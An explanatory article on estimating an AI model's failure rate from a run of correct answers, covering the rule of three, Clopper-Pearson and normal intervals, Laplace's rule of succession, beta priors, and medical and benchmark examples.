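# How much an error-free run of AI answers tells you about the failure rate

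## What a run of correct answers is evidence about

A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT, answers some share of queries wrongly, and that share is its failure rate. Testers usually estimate it by giving the model a set of queries and counting the errors. With strong models, the count is often zero. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) mentions AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition on which GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro both had perfect scores. A zero is hard to interpret because a model that errs once in 10,000 answers will nearly always get through a short test without a mistake, and so will one that errs once in a million. At a million queries a day, the first would make about 100 mistakes and the second about one.

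Suppose an AI assistant has answered 300 queries in a row correctly. This run does not prove that answer 301 will be correct, though few people would call it worthless as evidence. Estimating the probability that answer 301 is wrong requires some definitions, because the run is evidence about one particular quantity and is easily mistaken for evidence about a similar one.

### Trials, judges and the failure rate

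In a trial, a tester puts one query to the model and a judge marks the answer right or wrong. The judge may be a person, a program or another model. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) treat the judge as an oracle that labels any text 0 or 1, and their examples range from a list of forbidden words to human moderators. An error-free run is a sequence of trials in which the judge records no failure.

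What counts as a failure is less settled for language models than for ordinary software. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) note that language models have no specification to depart from, as ordinary programs do, so people tend to count factual errors or disagreement with human experts as failures. The paper therefore defines a model's reliability relative to a chosen meaning of failure and a chosen way of scoring. It measures reliability over tasks, each of which may consist of several related prompts with one goal. For the assistant with 300 correct answers, one trial is one question and one reply.

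Automated judges miss some failures. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, checked their automated judge against one of the two authors, who scored 200 responses to safety-test prompts without seeing the judge's labels. The two agreed on 80% of responses, and the judge caught 76% of those the human marked as failures. Grading scripts can also be unreliable. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, re-ran a benchmark's own graders on the saved work of five AI agents. For each agent, between two and nine recorded passes came out as failures the second time. So, strictly, the assistant has 300 answers on which a judge recorded no error. For now, this section assumes that the judge was right every time.

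The failure rate, written p, is the probability that the answer to a query drawn at random from actual use is wrong. It is an average, and the weights in the average come from the usage distribution: how often each kind of query occurs in actual use. Reliability engineers call this the operational profile. Suppose that users send the assistant ten kinds of query, all equally common. It never fails on nine of them, and on the remaining kind it fails 10% of the time. Then

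p = (9/10 × 0%) + (1/10 × 10%) = 1%.

No kind of query in this example has a failure rate of 1%. Real models' errors can be just as unevenly spread. Kim and colleagues generated roughly 100,000 versions of a single school arithmetic problem about a juggler by changing its names and numbers. About 82% of the errors made by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, were on versions where the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

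Because p is a weighted average, it changes when the users change, even if the model stays the same. If the hard kind of query grew from a tenth of the assistant's traffic to half of it, p would rise from 1% to 5%. Usage does differ between groups. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users at work are over twice as likely as those outside work to have it carry out a task or make something. It also puts multimedia requests at 7.8% of ChatGPT messages worldwide but at more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. If the assistant failed on 10% of multimedia requests and on nothing else, p would be 0.78% worldwide and above 1% in Brazil. A run of 300 correct answers is therefore evidence only about the failure rate for the mix of queries it came from.

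### Which query arrives and which answer comes out

Chance determines both which query arrives in a trial and which answer the model produces. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The same prompt can therefore produce a correct answer one time and a wrong one another time.

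The temperature setting controls how readily a model picks less likely words. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's answers to one prompt and saw no harmful answers at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0. But failures can still occur at temperature 0. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports them in about 5.5% of answers at that setting, compared with roughly 7.6% at temperature 1.

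Each prompt has its own failure probability. This per-prompt failure probability is the chance that the model answers that prompt wrongly on a fresh run, with the model, its settings and the judge held constant. It can be anywhere from zero to close to 1. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes questions from GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, on which everyone who ran them got the same wrong answer, under different model conditions. Running such a question a hundred more times would produce a hundred errors, or nearly a hundred. Even a small change to a prompt can give it a different failure probability. When the experimenters shuffled the answer options on 48 of the questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content on only 56% of them.

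The failure rate p is the average of all these per-prompt probabilities, weighted by how often each prompt occurs. Knowing p can therefore tell you little about how often the AI fails on a particular prompt, and vice versa. The assistant above, which fails 10% of the time on a tenth of its queries, has p = 1%, and so does a rival that always fails on 1% of queries and never on the rest. A user of the assistant can usually get a right answer by asking again, but a user of the rival whose prompt is one of the bad ones will never get one, no matter how often they ask. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that average accuracy does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

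The two systems differ in where their variance, a measure of spread, comes from. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of a single score into the variance between questions, which comes from the choice of question, and the average variance within questions, which comes from sampling the answer. If a wrong answer scores 1 and a right one 0, the total is p(1 − p), or 0.0099 for both systems. For the assistant, 0.0009 of that comes from which query arrives and 0.0090 from which answer it samples. For the rival, all of it comes from which query arrives. A test that asks each question once measures only the total variance.

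Measured systems lie between these extremes. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 professional tasks and found a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, so results depended more on the task than on chance differences between runs. But of the 24 tasks the model passed at least once, it passed only 12 all five times. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, compares two sets of questions on which the models tested averaged about 83%. Results on word problems about small tables varied more from question to question than results on logical fallacies, but less between attempts at the same question.

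Broadwater and Broadwater show that five answers per prompt can be enough to estimate a model's overall failure rate but too few to find the prompts that cause the failures. They gave 5,694 safety-test prompts to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, and collected five answers per prompt in one run and 150 in another. The share of unsafe answers was almost the same in both runs, 7.50% and 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. Five answers miss many of these prompts because a prompt that fails 10% of the time still has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of producing five safe answers.

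If the assistant's tester used 300 different queries, the run is evidence about p but hardly at all about any one prompt, because a single answer can only give an observed rate of 0 or 1 for its prompt. Asking the same question 300 times would instead give the tester a lot of evidence about that prompt and very little about p. If the tester picks the query at random and the assistant is as described, there is a nine in ten chance that it will be of an easy kind and all 300 answers will be correct, which would look just as impressive as an error-free run on 300 different queries.

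Before the next query arrives, the probability that answer 301 will be wrong is p. Once a user has typed the query, the relevant probability is that of failure on that particular prompt, which might be zero or might be 10%.

### Many failure rates fit the same run

The obvious estimate of p is failures divided by trials, which here is 0/300, or zero. This estimate also fits the data best in a technical sense, because a model that never fails is certain to produce an error-free run, while any other model is less likely to, though perhaps only slightly.

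Nearly all the standard methods for working out how much a run of correct answers tells you about the failure rate assume that the trials are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Identically distributed means that each trial has the same failure probability, p. This can hold even when some queries are harder than others, because nobody knows before a query arrives which kind it will be, and the chance of failure is the same each time if every query comes from the same usage distribution. Independent means that the outcome of one trial gives no information about another to somebody who already knows p. The run is evidence for somebody who does not know p, because every correct answer is a reason to think that p is lower.

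Whether real trials meet the assumption depends on how the tester runs them. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues defend it for tests that start each task in a fresh session, with no memory of earlier tasks, but say it fails for agents that carry memory from task to task.

Under the i.i.d. assumption probabilities multiply. Each trial succeeds with probability 1 − p, so 300 in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This holds for the assistant with the single weak kind of query and equally for its rival, since both have the same p. For several values of p the formula gives:

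| Failure rate p | Failures per million queries | Chance of 300 correct answers in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 200 | 5,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 50 | 20,000 | 0.2% |

The run is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 50. But a system that fails on 1 in 200 queries would still produce such a run more than one time in five, and the run does little to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000. Reporting the failure rate as zero leaves out this information.

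Taking an error-free run to mean a failure rate of zero can mislead in practice. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, came to the subject through an experimental programme that screened newborns' blood for rare metabolic disorders. About 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative when Smith's daughter became the first to test positive, for a disorder that affected about one newborn in 250,000. If the false-positive rate were 0/13,000, she would certainly have had the disorder. Winkler and colleagues combined the run with what medical experts knew about the test and put the rate at 1 in 14,000, which gave a 5.3% probability that she had it.

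### Confidence and probability

If zero is a poor estimate of the failure rate, the natural replacement is a limit that the rate probably does not exceed. "Probably" can mean two different things here.

The more common claim is a confidence statement. A 95% upper confidence bound is a limit calculated by a procedure whose results are above the true failure rate, p, in at least 95% of repetitions, whatever p is. If a thousand teams each drew their own 300 queries, counted the errors and applied the same formula, their limits would vary with their counts, and at least 950 or so would be above p. The 95% describes how often the formula gives a limit above p across all the teams. The assistant's tester is one such team, with a single limit that is either above p or not.

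A probability statement is about this assistant: given its 300 correct answers, there is a 95% probability that its failure rate is below some value. People easily mistake the confidence statement for this one. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call this mistake the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy" and illustrate it with a deliberately silly procedure. Take two random measurements of some unknown average. If the first is larger than the second, report an interval that contains every number, and otherwise report an interval that contains none. Half of all such intervals contain the true average, so this is a valid 50% confidence procedure. Yet anyone who looks at the interval knows for certain whether it contains the average. Jerzy Neyman, who laid the formal foundation for confidence intervals, denied that the stated percentage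 was the probability that the interval from a particular sample contains the true value.

The word "confidence" makes this worse because in everyday language it sounds like a degree of belief. *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* describes a survey that gave people a 95% confidence interval for a mean, from 0.1 to 0.4, and asked whether the mean therefore had a 95% probability of being in that range. That conclusion does not follow under any common definition of probability.

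The confidence statement doesn't account for how plausible the different failure rates were before the test, which statisticians call a prior. Suppose a supplier sells two makes of assistant, one that fails once in 1,000 queries and one that fails once in 50. A buyer tests one of them and gets 300 correct answers. If the two makes are equally common, the probability that the buyer has the worse one is about 0.3%. If the worse make outnumbers the better one by 999 to 1, that probability is about 76%. An upper confidence bound would be the same in both cases, because its formula uses only the 300 trials and the zero failures.

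## The upper bound after zero failures

A system with failure rate p gets n independent trials right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. The upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which that probability has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking the nth root of both sides gives 1 − p = 0.05^(1/n), so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For the assistant with 300 correct answers, the 300th root of 0.05 is about 0.9901, and the bound is 0.99%.

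Suppose testers report an upper bound of 0.99% whenever they see no failures in 300 trials. The bound is wrong only if the true failure rate is above 0.99%, and an assistant that fails that often gets through 300 trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. So whatever the true failure rate is, testers report a bound that is too low in fewer than one test in twenty, which is the 95% guarantee.

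It is easy to put 0.95 in the formula where 0.05 belongs. Browne made this mistake in a letter about the paper by Winkler and colleagues, published in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (Browne and Eddings, 2002). He gave the exact bound as 1 − 0.95^(1/n), and Winkler's published reply corrected him. For 300 trials the wrong formula gives 0.017%, which is 58 times too low. An assistant with that failure rate would get through 300 trials without an error 95% of the time, but one that fails six times as often would still do so about 74% of the time, so an error-free run cannot rule out the higher rate.

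### The rule of three

Most people use a shortcut, 3/n, known as the rule of three. To derive it, take natural logarithms of both sides of the first equation:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −2.996.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. For the assistant, this gives 3/300, or 1%. Another way to see this is that a system with a failure rate of 3/n averages three failures in n trials, so it has about a 5% chance of having none.

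Both approximations increase the result, so 3/n is always slightly above the exact bound. The table compares the two bounds and gives the number of wrong answers per million queries that the exact bound allows.

| Error-free trials | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three | Failures per million queries at the exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 259,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 95,000 |
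| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 29,500 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | 2,990 |
| 10,000 | 0.02995% | 0.03% | 300 |

The shortcut 3/n is poor only for short runs. Browne calculated that it is 7.8% too high at 20 trials, relative to the exact bound, and still over 2% too high at 80. He suggested 3/(n + 1.7) instead, which is within about 1% of the exact bound for three or more trials. *A modified rule of three for the one-sided binomial confidence interval* (Turpin, Patin and colleagues, 2023) proposed a formula equivalent to 1 − e^(−3/n), which gives 25.92% for ten trials, where the exact bound is 25.89%. Winkler objected to such refinements, arguing that people with so few trials should instead think hard about what they knew beforehand. For the assistant, the choice of formula changes the bound by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

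The multiplier is 3 because the confidence level is 95%, which is only a convention. For 99% confidence the multiplier is 4.61, and for 99.5% it is 5.30. Medical Algorithms' *Rule of Thumb by Rumke for the Upper Confidence Limits* lists all three. A tester who wants 99% confidence has to report a bound of 1.5% from the same 300 answers.

A bound also has the same units as the trials behind it. Cook's *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* gives the example of a proofreader who finds no typos. Both 200 clean pages and 200 clean sentences give a bound of 1.5%, but the first is a rate per page and the second a rate per sentence. The assistant's 0.99% is a rate per reply. If a typical conversation has ten replies, the same bound allows a wrong answer in nearly 10% of conversations.

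### How many trials a target requires

Testers often start with a target failure rate p and need to know how many error-free trials would support it. Solving the same equation for n gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), rounded up to a whole number.

| Failure rate to rule out | Error-free trials needed at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
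| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Each tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes ten times as many trials. The extra confidence costs only about half as many again.

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses this calculation for a program that flags text as written by AI. To show with 95% confidence that the program wrongly flags fewer than one human-written document in 1,000, an auditor needs to test 2,995 such documents with no false alarms. For one in 100,000, the number is about 300,000. A person marking one answer a minute for eight hours a day would need 625 working days to mark 300,000 answers.

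### What doctors used it for

Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* presented the rule to doctors. The statistician Louis had written about the same problem two years earlier. Their examples, as Winkler and colleagues retell them, include a surgeon with a perfect record so far, a vaccine trial with no major side effects and an airline that has never had a fatality.

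Their worked example is about a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a report on a new agent describes 167 patients with no reactions. This doesn't show that the new agent is safer, because the rule of three puts the upper bound on its risk at 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. With the old agent, the chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients is about 78%. It would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction to show, at 95% confidence, that the new agent is safer.

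Surgeons were slow to adopt the rule of three, according to *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995), which reported that they were claiming zero deaths, or even zero complications, for the new keyhole operations. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of appendix and gallbladder removals, none of which reported a major blood-vessel injury that led to the loss of a limb or death. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. The 12% bound corresponds to a series of only about 25 patients. They called it "premature or even irresponsible" to recommend an operation as the method of choice based on one such study.

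*Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) reports that researchers who observe no adverse events often omit the confidence interval, partly because the usual approximate formulas fail at zero. In the same year, Jovanovic and Levy re-examined the rule of three, including its accuracy in small samples. They also derived a version that starts from a prior, which belongs with Laplace's rule of succession and beta priors.

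### The Clopper–Pearson interval

The tester has to choose a method before knowing how many failures there will be, so the method has to work for any number. The standard method is much older than the rule of three. Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, gave limits that contain the true proportion in a specified percentage of repeated samples. They published charts because the calculation was laborious by hand.

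Suppose the tester sees x failures in n trials, and let X stand for the number of failures in a fresh test of the same size. If the failure rate is p, the probability of exactly k failures is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials fail. For a 95% interval, the lower and upper limits are the values of p that solve these two equations:

- lower limit: the probability that X is x or more equals 2.5%
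- upper limit: the probability that X is x or fewer equals 2.5%

The upper limit is the failure rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a 2.5% chance of occurring, and the lower limit is the rate at which a result at least as bad would have that same chance.

With zero failures, the upper equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025. The lower equation has no solution, because the probability of zero or more failures is always 100%, so the lower limit is set at zero. A tester who needs only the upper limit can use the whole 5% in the upper equation, which gives the earlier bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

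A lower bound of zero is correct but can be unhelpful. Nazeri and colleagues wanted to prove that a model produces harmful text at least some stated fraction of the time. When a sample contained no harmful text, the Clopper–Pearson method could only give a lower bound of zero, and getting a bound above zero for rare harms takes a very large sample.

### Why it covers more often than stated

The interval includes the true failure rate in at least 95% of repetitions, and usually in more because failures come in whole numbers. In a test with 300 trials, the one-sided upper bound is 0.99% after no failures, 1.57% after one and 2.08% after two, with no possible values in between.

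If the true rate is 0.9%, every possible bound is above it, so the bound is always right. If the true rate is 1%, the bound is too low only when there are no failures, which happens 4.9% of the time. At 1.5% this happens only 1.1% of the time, because a system that fails that often seldom has an error-free run. Just above 1.57%, the bound after one failure is also too low, and the share of wrong bounds jumps back to about 4.9%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which uses Clopper–Pearson limits to certify the reliability of AI agents, proves that the bound is too low at most 5% of the time for every number of trials and every true rate.

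Statisticians disagree about whether the extra coverage is a fault. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, found that the coverage of the two-sided 95% interval, averaged over all possible rates, is 99.0% for 5 trials and 97.3% for 30. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call the interval "wastefully conservative" unless the guarantee is required. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that some regulators do require it.

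After an error-free run, the Clopper–Pearson coverage guarantee adds little to the upper limit. The score interval, which Agresti and Coull recommend instead, has an upper limit of 3.84/(n + 3.84) when there are no failures. For the assistant that is 1.26%, slightly higher than the two-sided Clopper–Pearson limit of 1.22%. The score interval also has its worst coverage at very low failure rates, which strong models are likely to have. With 300 trials, its coverage drops to about 84% when the true rate is near 0.06%. At that rate, about 16% of tests contain at least one failure, and even one failure puts the interval's lower limit above the true rate.

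### The textbook interval collapses

Introductory courses teach a different formula, based on the bell-shaped normal distribution. If p̂ is the observed failure rate, the 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

With no failures, p̂ is zero, so the square root is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The formula uses the failures in the sample to estimate the spread of possible results, and this sample has no failures.

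This makes the interval wrong whenever a system that sometimes fails has an error-free run. A system that fails on 1 in 200 queries gets through 300 trials without a failure 22% of the time, so its 95% interval covers the true rate at most 78% of the time. Coverage is worse at lower failure rates, and Brown and colleagues point out that it approaches zero as the rate does.

The problem remains after one or two failures. With a true rate of 0.5%, Brown and colleagues found that coverage rises slowly with the number of trials to 94.5% at 591 trials, then falls to 79.2% at 592. It falls because, at 592 trials, the upper end of the interval from a test with exactly one failure is just below 0.5%, and about 15% of tests have exactly one failure. Textbooks warn that the formula needs enough data, but Brown and colleagues collected the warnings from 11 popular texts and judged them defective.

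### One side or two

The assistant's failure rate now has two 95% upper limits, 0.99% and 1.22%. The lower one is a one-sided bound, which allows up to a 5% chance of understating the failure rate. The higher one is the top of a two-sided interval, which allows up to 2.5% for understating the rate and 2.5% for overstating it. Agresti and Coull give 3.69/n as a shortcut for the two-sided limit after zero failures, in place of 3/n.

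Somebody who only wants to know how bad the failure rate might be can use the one-sided bound, but has to decide on it before the test. Using the two-sided interval in general and switching to the one-sided bound when there are no failures can reduce coverage below 95%, even though the lower limit is zero in that case anyway. The online calculator at StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals* did something like this from 2004 until August 2007, when it was changed back for this reason. In a test with 300 trials and a true rate of 1%, for example, with this switch the interval misses the true rate whenever there are no failures (4.9% of tests) or at least eight (1.1%), so coverage is about 94%.

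### What a single failure does

If one of the 300 answers had been wrong, the upper bound would come from the two ways of having at most one failure:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ + 300 × p × (1 − p)²⁹⁹ = 0.05.

The solution is 1.57%. In general, the one-sided bound is about 4.74/n after one failure and about 6.3/n after two. The first failure raises the bound by more than half. To get a bound under 1%, a tester needs 473 trials with one failure, compared with 299 with none.

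But the tester has to choose between these plans in advance. Suppose he plans for 299 trials, sees one failure and decides to carry on to 473, passing the assistant if there are no more failures. An assistant that fails 1% of the time passes the first stage 5.0% of the time and passes after the extension another 2.6% of the time, so the chance of wrongly passing it rises to 7.6%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* likewise states that the auditor must fix the number of trials before seeing any outcomes, and that stopping rules that depend on the outcomes need a different procedure.

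The formula also does not apply to a claim of "300 in a row" if the supplier searched a long record for its best streak. An assistant that fails once in 100 queries will produce a streak of 300 correct answers within about 1,940 queries, on average.

### Misreadings of the bound

Reading the result as a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 1% can be badly wrong. Suppose every assistant that a company tests fails on 2% of queries. Only about one in 430 tests of 300 queries will be error-free, and in each of those the reported bound of 0.99% will be wrong. Across all the tests, the bound is still correct at least 95% of the time, because nearly all the tests with errors give bounds above 2%.

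Eddings interprets the bound without using a prior or imaginary repetitions. The 95% bound is the failure rate at which an error-free run is one-twentieth as likely as it would be for a system that never fails. Anyone who finds one-twentieth arbitrary can choose another ratio. For the assistant, one-eighth gives a bound of 0.69%, and one thirty-second gives 1.15%.

An upper bound of 1% is the highest failure rate that the test doesn't rule out at the chosen confidence. The true rate may be far lower, so it is also a mistake to say that the assistant's failure rate is 1%. Eypasch and colleagues warned that a small series of operations has a higher bound than a large one even if the operation is no more dangerous. Similarly, an assistant with 100 correct answers has a bound of 2.95% and one with 10,000 has a bound of 0.03%, but the first may be just as good, with a higher bound only because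 it was tested less.

Using the bound as an estimate can do harm even when the aim is to be cautious. In the newborn screening case, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/13,000 for the false-positive rate. Winkler and colleagues show that treating this bound as the actual rate puts the baby's chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, compared with their own estimate of 5.3%. Overestimating the false-positive rate makes a real disease look less likely.

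Even if the bound holds, the assistant can still get later answers wrong. At a failure rate of 0.99%, it would make about three mistakes in its next 300 answers and about 9,900 in a million. To find out whether to expect that many or far fewer, a company has to test for longer or use other evidence.

### A perfect benchmark score

The same arithmetic applies to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions on which developers compare models. LLM Stats' *AIME 2025*, a leaderboard covering 113 models, puts GPT-5.2 Pro first on the American mathematics competition with a score of 1.000. The test has 30 problems, so the error-free run has n = 30, and the upper bound is

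1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%.

A model that gets nearly one such problem in ten wrong could therefore still get a perfect score. A model that fails on 5% of them would get all 30 right 21% of the time. The bound also applies only to problems of this kind, which may not resemble what users ask.

The 2026 competition also has 30 problems. Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026), part of a UK government collection of model tests, reports each model's accuracy with its standard error, a measure of how much the accuracy would vary from test to test. If a model answers all 30 correctly, the standard error is zero, for the same reason that the textbook interval has zero width. The one-sided upper bound on the failure rate would again be 9.5%.

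A model that missed one problem would score 96.7%, and the upper bound on its failure rate would be 14.9%. The two ranges overlap almost entirely, so a one-problem difference is weak evidence that the model with the perfect score is better. To bring the bound below 1%, a model would have to answer 299 problems without a mistake, about ten years' worth of competitions.

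## Laplace's rule of succession and beta priors

An upper bound of 0.99% does not give the probability that answer 301 will be wrong, because calculating that probability requires a prior. The classic example is in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902), where the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated the odds that the sun would rise the next day. He assumed that recorded history began 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, earlier. Since the sun had risen on every one of those days, he put the odds at 1,826,214 to one.

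A smaller example from the same chapter shows the method. An urn contains two balls, each of which may be white or black. Somebody draws a ball, puts it back, draws again and gets white both times. The urn must then hold either two white balls or one of each colour. Two white draws are certain from an urn with two white balls and have a 1/4 chance from a mixed one. If both urns were equally plausible beforehand, their probabilities are now 4/5 and 1/5, so the third draw is white with probability

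(4/5 × 1) + (1/5 × 1/2) = 9/10.

The steps are the same as with the two urns, except that a failure rate can take any value from 0 to 1.

### Deriving the rule

Laplace started from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A system with failure rate p gets n answers right in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so after the run the posterior is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. The area under that curve from 0 to 1 is 1/(n + 1), and multiplying by n + 1 makes the total probability 1. The predictive failure probability is the average of p over this posterior:

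∫₀¹ p × (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2).

This is the rule of succession. For the assistant with 300 correct answers it gives 1/302, or 0.33%.

The same result follows without calculus. Suppose p is a random number between 0 and 1, and each trial has its own random number and fails if that number is below p. After n trials without a failure, p is the lowest of the n + 1 numbers so far. The next trial fails only if its number is lower still, which makes it the lowest of n + 2. Each of the n + 2 numbers has the same chance of being the lowest, so the probability is 1/(n + 2).

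Laplace contrasted his rule with an earlier answer by the naturalist Buffon, who put the probability of no sunrise at 1/2 raised to the number of past days. For 300 correct answers, Buffon's method would make the chance of a failure about 1 in 10⁹⁰. But this is the probability that a system that fails half the time would produce such a run. It doesn't rule out a system that fails on 1 query in 1,000, which would often produce one.

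The posterior also gives an upper limit on the failure rate. Under the uniform prior, the probability that the rate is above some value p is (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹. Setting this to 5% gives the same equation as the exact confidence bound, but with one extra trial, so the shortcut is 3/(n + 1) instead of 3/n. For the assistant, the limit is 0.990%, compared with 0.994% for the confidence bound.

Anyone who holds the uniform prior can assign a 95% probability to the assistant's failure rate being below this limit, which the confidence bound alone does not justify. The two limits nearly match because of the choice of prior. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) showed in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that, among the common priors meant to express ignorance, only the uniform prior and one due to Zellner agree with the rule of three.

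### The next 300 answers

Users rarely care about one answer only. The chance that the next m answers are all correct comes from the same picture of random numbers. The number p is the lowest of the first n + 1, and all m new trials succeed if it is still the lowest of n + 1 + m. The probability of this is

(n + 1)/(n + 1 + m).

For m = 300, this probability is 301/601, or 50.1%, so after 300 correct answers the assistant is about as likely as not to give another 300 without an error.

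| Further answers | Chance that all are correct | The same chance if the failure rate were known to be exactly 1/302 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90.9% | 90.5% |
| 100 | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| 300 | 50.1% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 23.1% | 3.6% |
| 10,000 | 2.9% | practically zero |

The last column shows the error from treating 0.33% as the assistant's actual failure rate. The figure is an average over many possible rates, some of them far lower. If the assistant gets through the next 300 answers without a failure, it probably has one of the low rates and is likely to get through many more.

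People have made a similar mistake with the rule of three. Since the bound is 3/n, they have taken 3 to be a reasonable upper limit on the number of failures in the next n trials. Tuyl and colleagues point out that 3 is a limit on the average number of failures, and the actual number varies around its average. Under the uniform prior, after 300 error-free answers, the chance of at least one failure in the next 300 is about 1/2, the chance of at least two is about 1/4, and it roughly halves with each further failure. The probability of three or fewer failures is 93.9%, slightly short of 95%, and the probability of four or fewer is 97.0%, so Tuyl and colleagues suggest a "Rule of Four" for the number of failures.

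The answer also changes a little with the choice of unit. If the tester treats the 300 answers as three error-free batches of 100, the chance that the next three batches are error-free is 4/7, or 57%. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* addresses this problem for historical events, where the choice between counting in years and counting in days is arbitrary. It replaces Laplace's rule with a formula in which an event that has not happened in a period T has a chance of T/(T + t) of not happening in a further period t. When the two periods are equally long, the chance is exactly one half in any unit.

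### Beta priors

The uniform prior belongs to a family called beta priors. The density of Beta(a, b) is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, and its average is a/(a + b). Multiplying it by (1 − p)ⁿ gives Beta(a, b + n), so n correct answers simply add n to b, and a wrong answer would add 1 to a. The prior thus acts like a failures and b successes seen before the test. After an error-free run, the predictive failure probability is

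a/(a + b + n).

The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). Another common choice is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), which puts more weight on failure rates near 0 and 1. A sceptic who expected the assistant to fail on about one query in ten might choose Beta(2, 18), which amounts to having seen 2 failures in 20 trials.

| Prior | Average failure rate before the test | Predictive failure probability after 300 correct answers | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance that the next 300 are all correct |
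|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 0.33% | 0.99% | 50% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 50% | 0.17% | 0.64% | 71% |
| Sceptical, Beta(2, 18) | 10% | 0.63% | 1.48% | 27% |

Setting a and b to zero gives Beta(0, 0), an improper prior, meaning that the area under its density is infinite and it is not a real probability distribution. Its appeal is that it adds no imaginary trials and so seems to express pure ignorance. Updating it on data produces a real distribution only if the data include at least one failure and one success. After an error-free run the formula gives 0/300, or zero, and with that estimate the newborn would have been certain to have the metabolic disorder.

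The predictive probabilities differ because, with no failures observed, the numerator is just a, the number of imaginary failures in the prior. The value of b hardly matters unless it is comparable to n. A longer run lowers every figure in the table but does not bring the ratios between them close to 1. After 300,000 correct answers, the Jeffreys prior would still give half the uniform prior's figure. Ten observed failures would bring the two within about 5% of each other, since the numerators would be 10.5 and 11.

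### The dispute over which prior to use

Statisticians call the uniform and Jeffreys priors noninformative because these priors are meant to have little effect on the result. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, argues that they can look excessively informative, especially when there are few events. Kerman proposes Beta(1/3, 1/3) instead, which makes the true rate about equally likely to be above or below the estimate that best fits the data. After an error-free run that estimate is zero, and no failure rate can be below it, so the prior loses this advantage. For the assistant, it gives a predictive failure probability of 0.11%.

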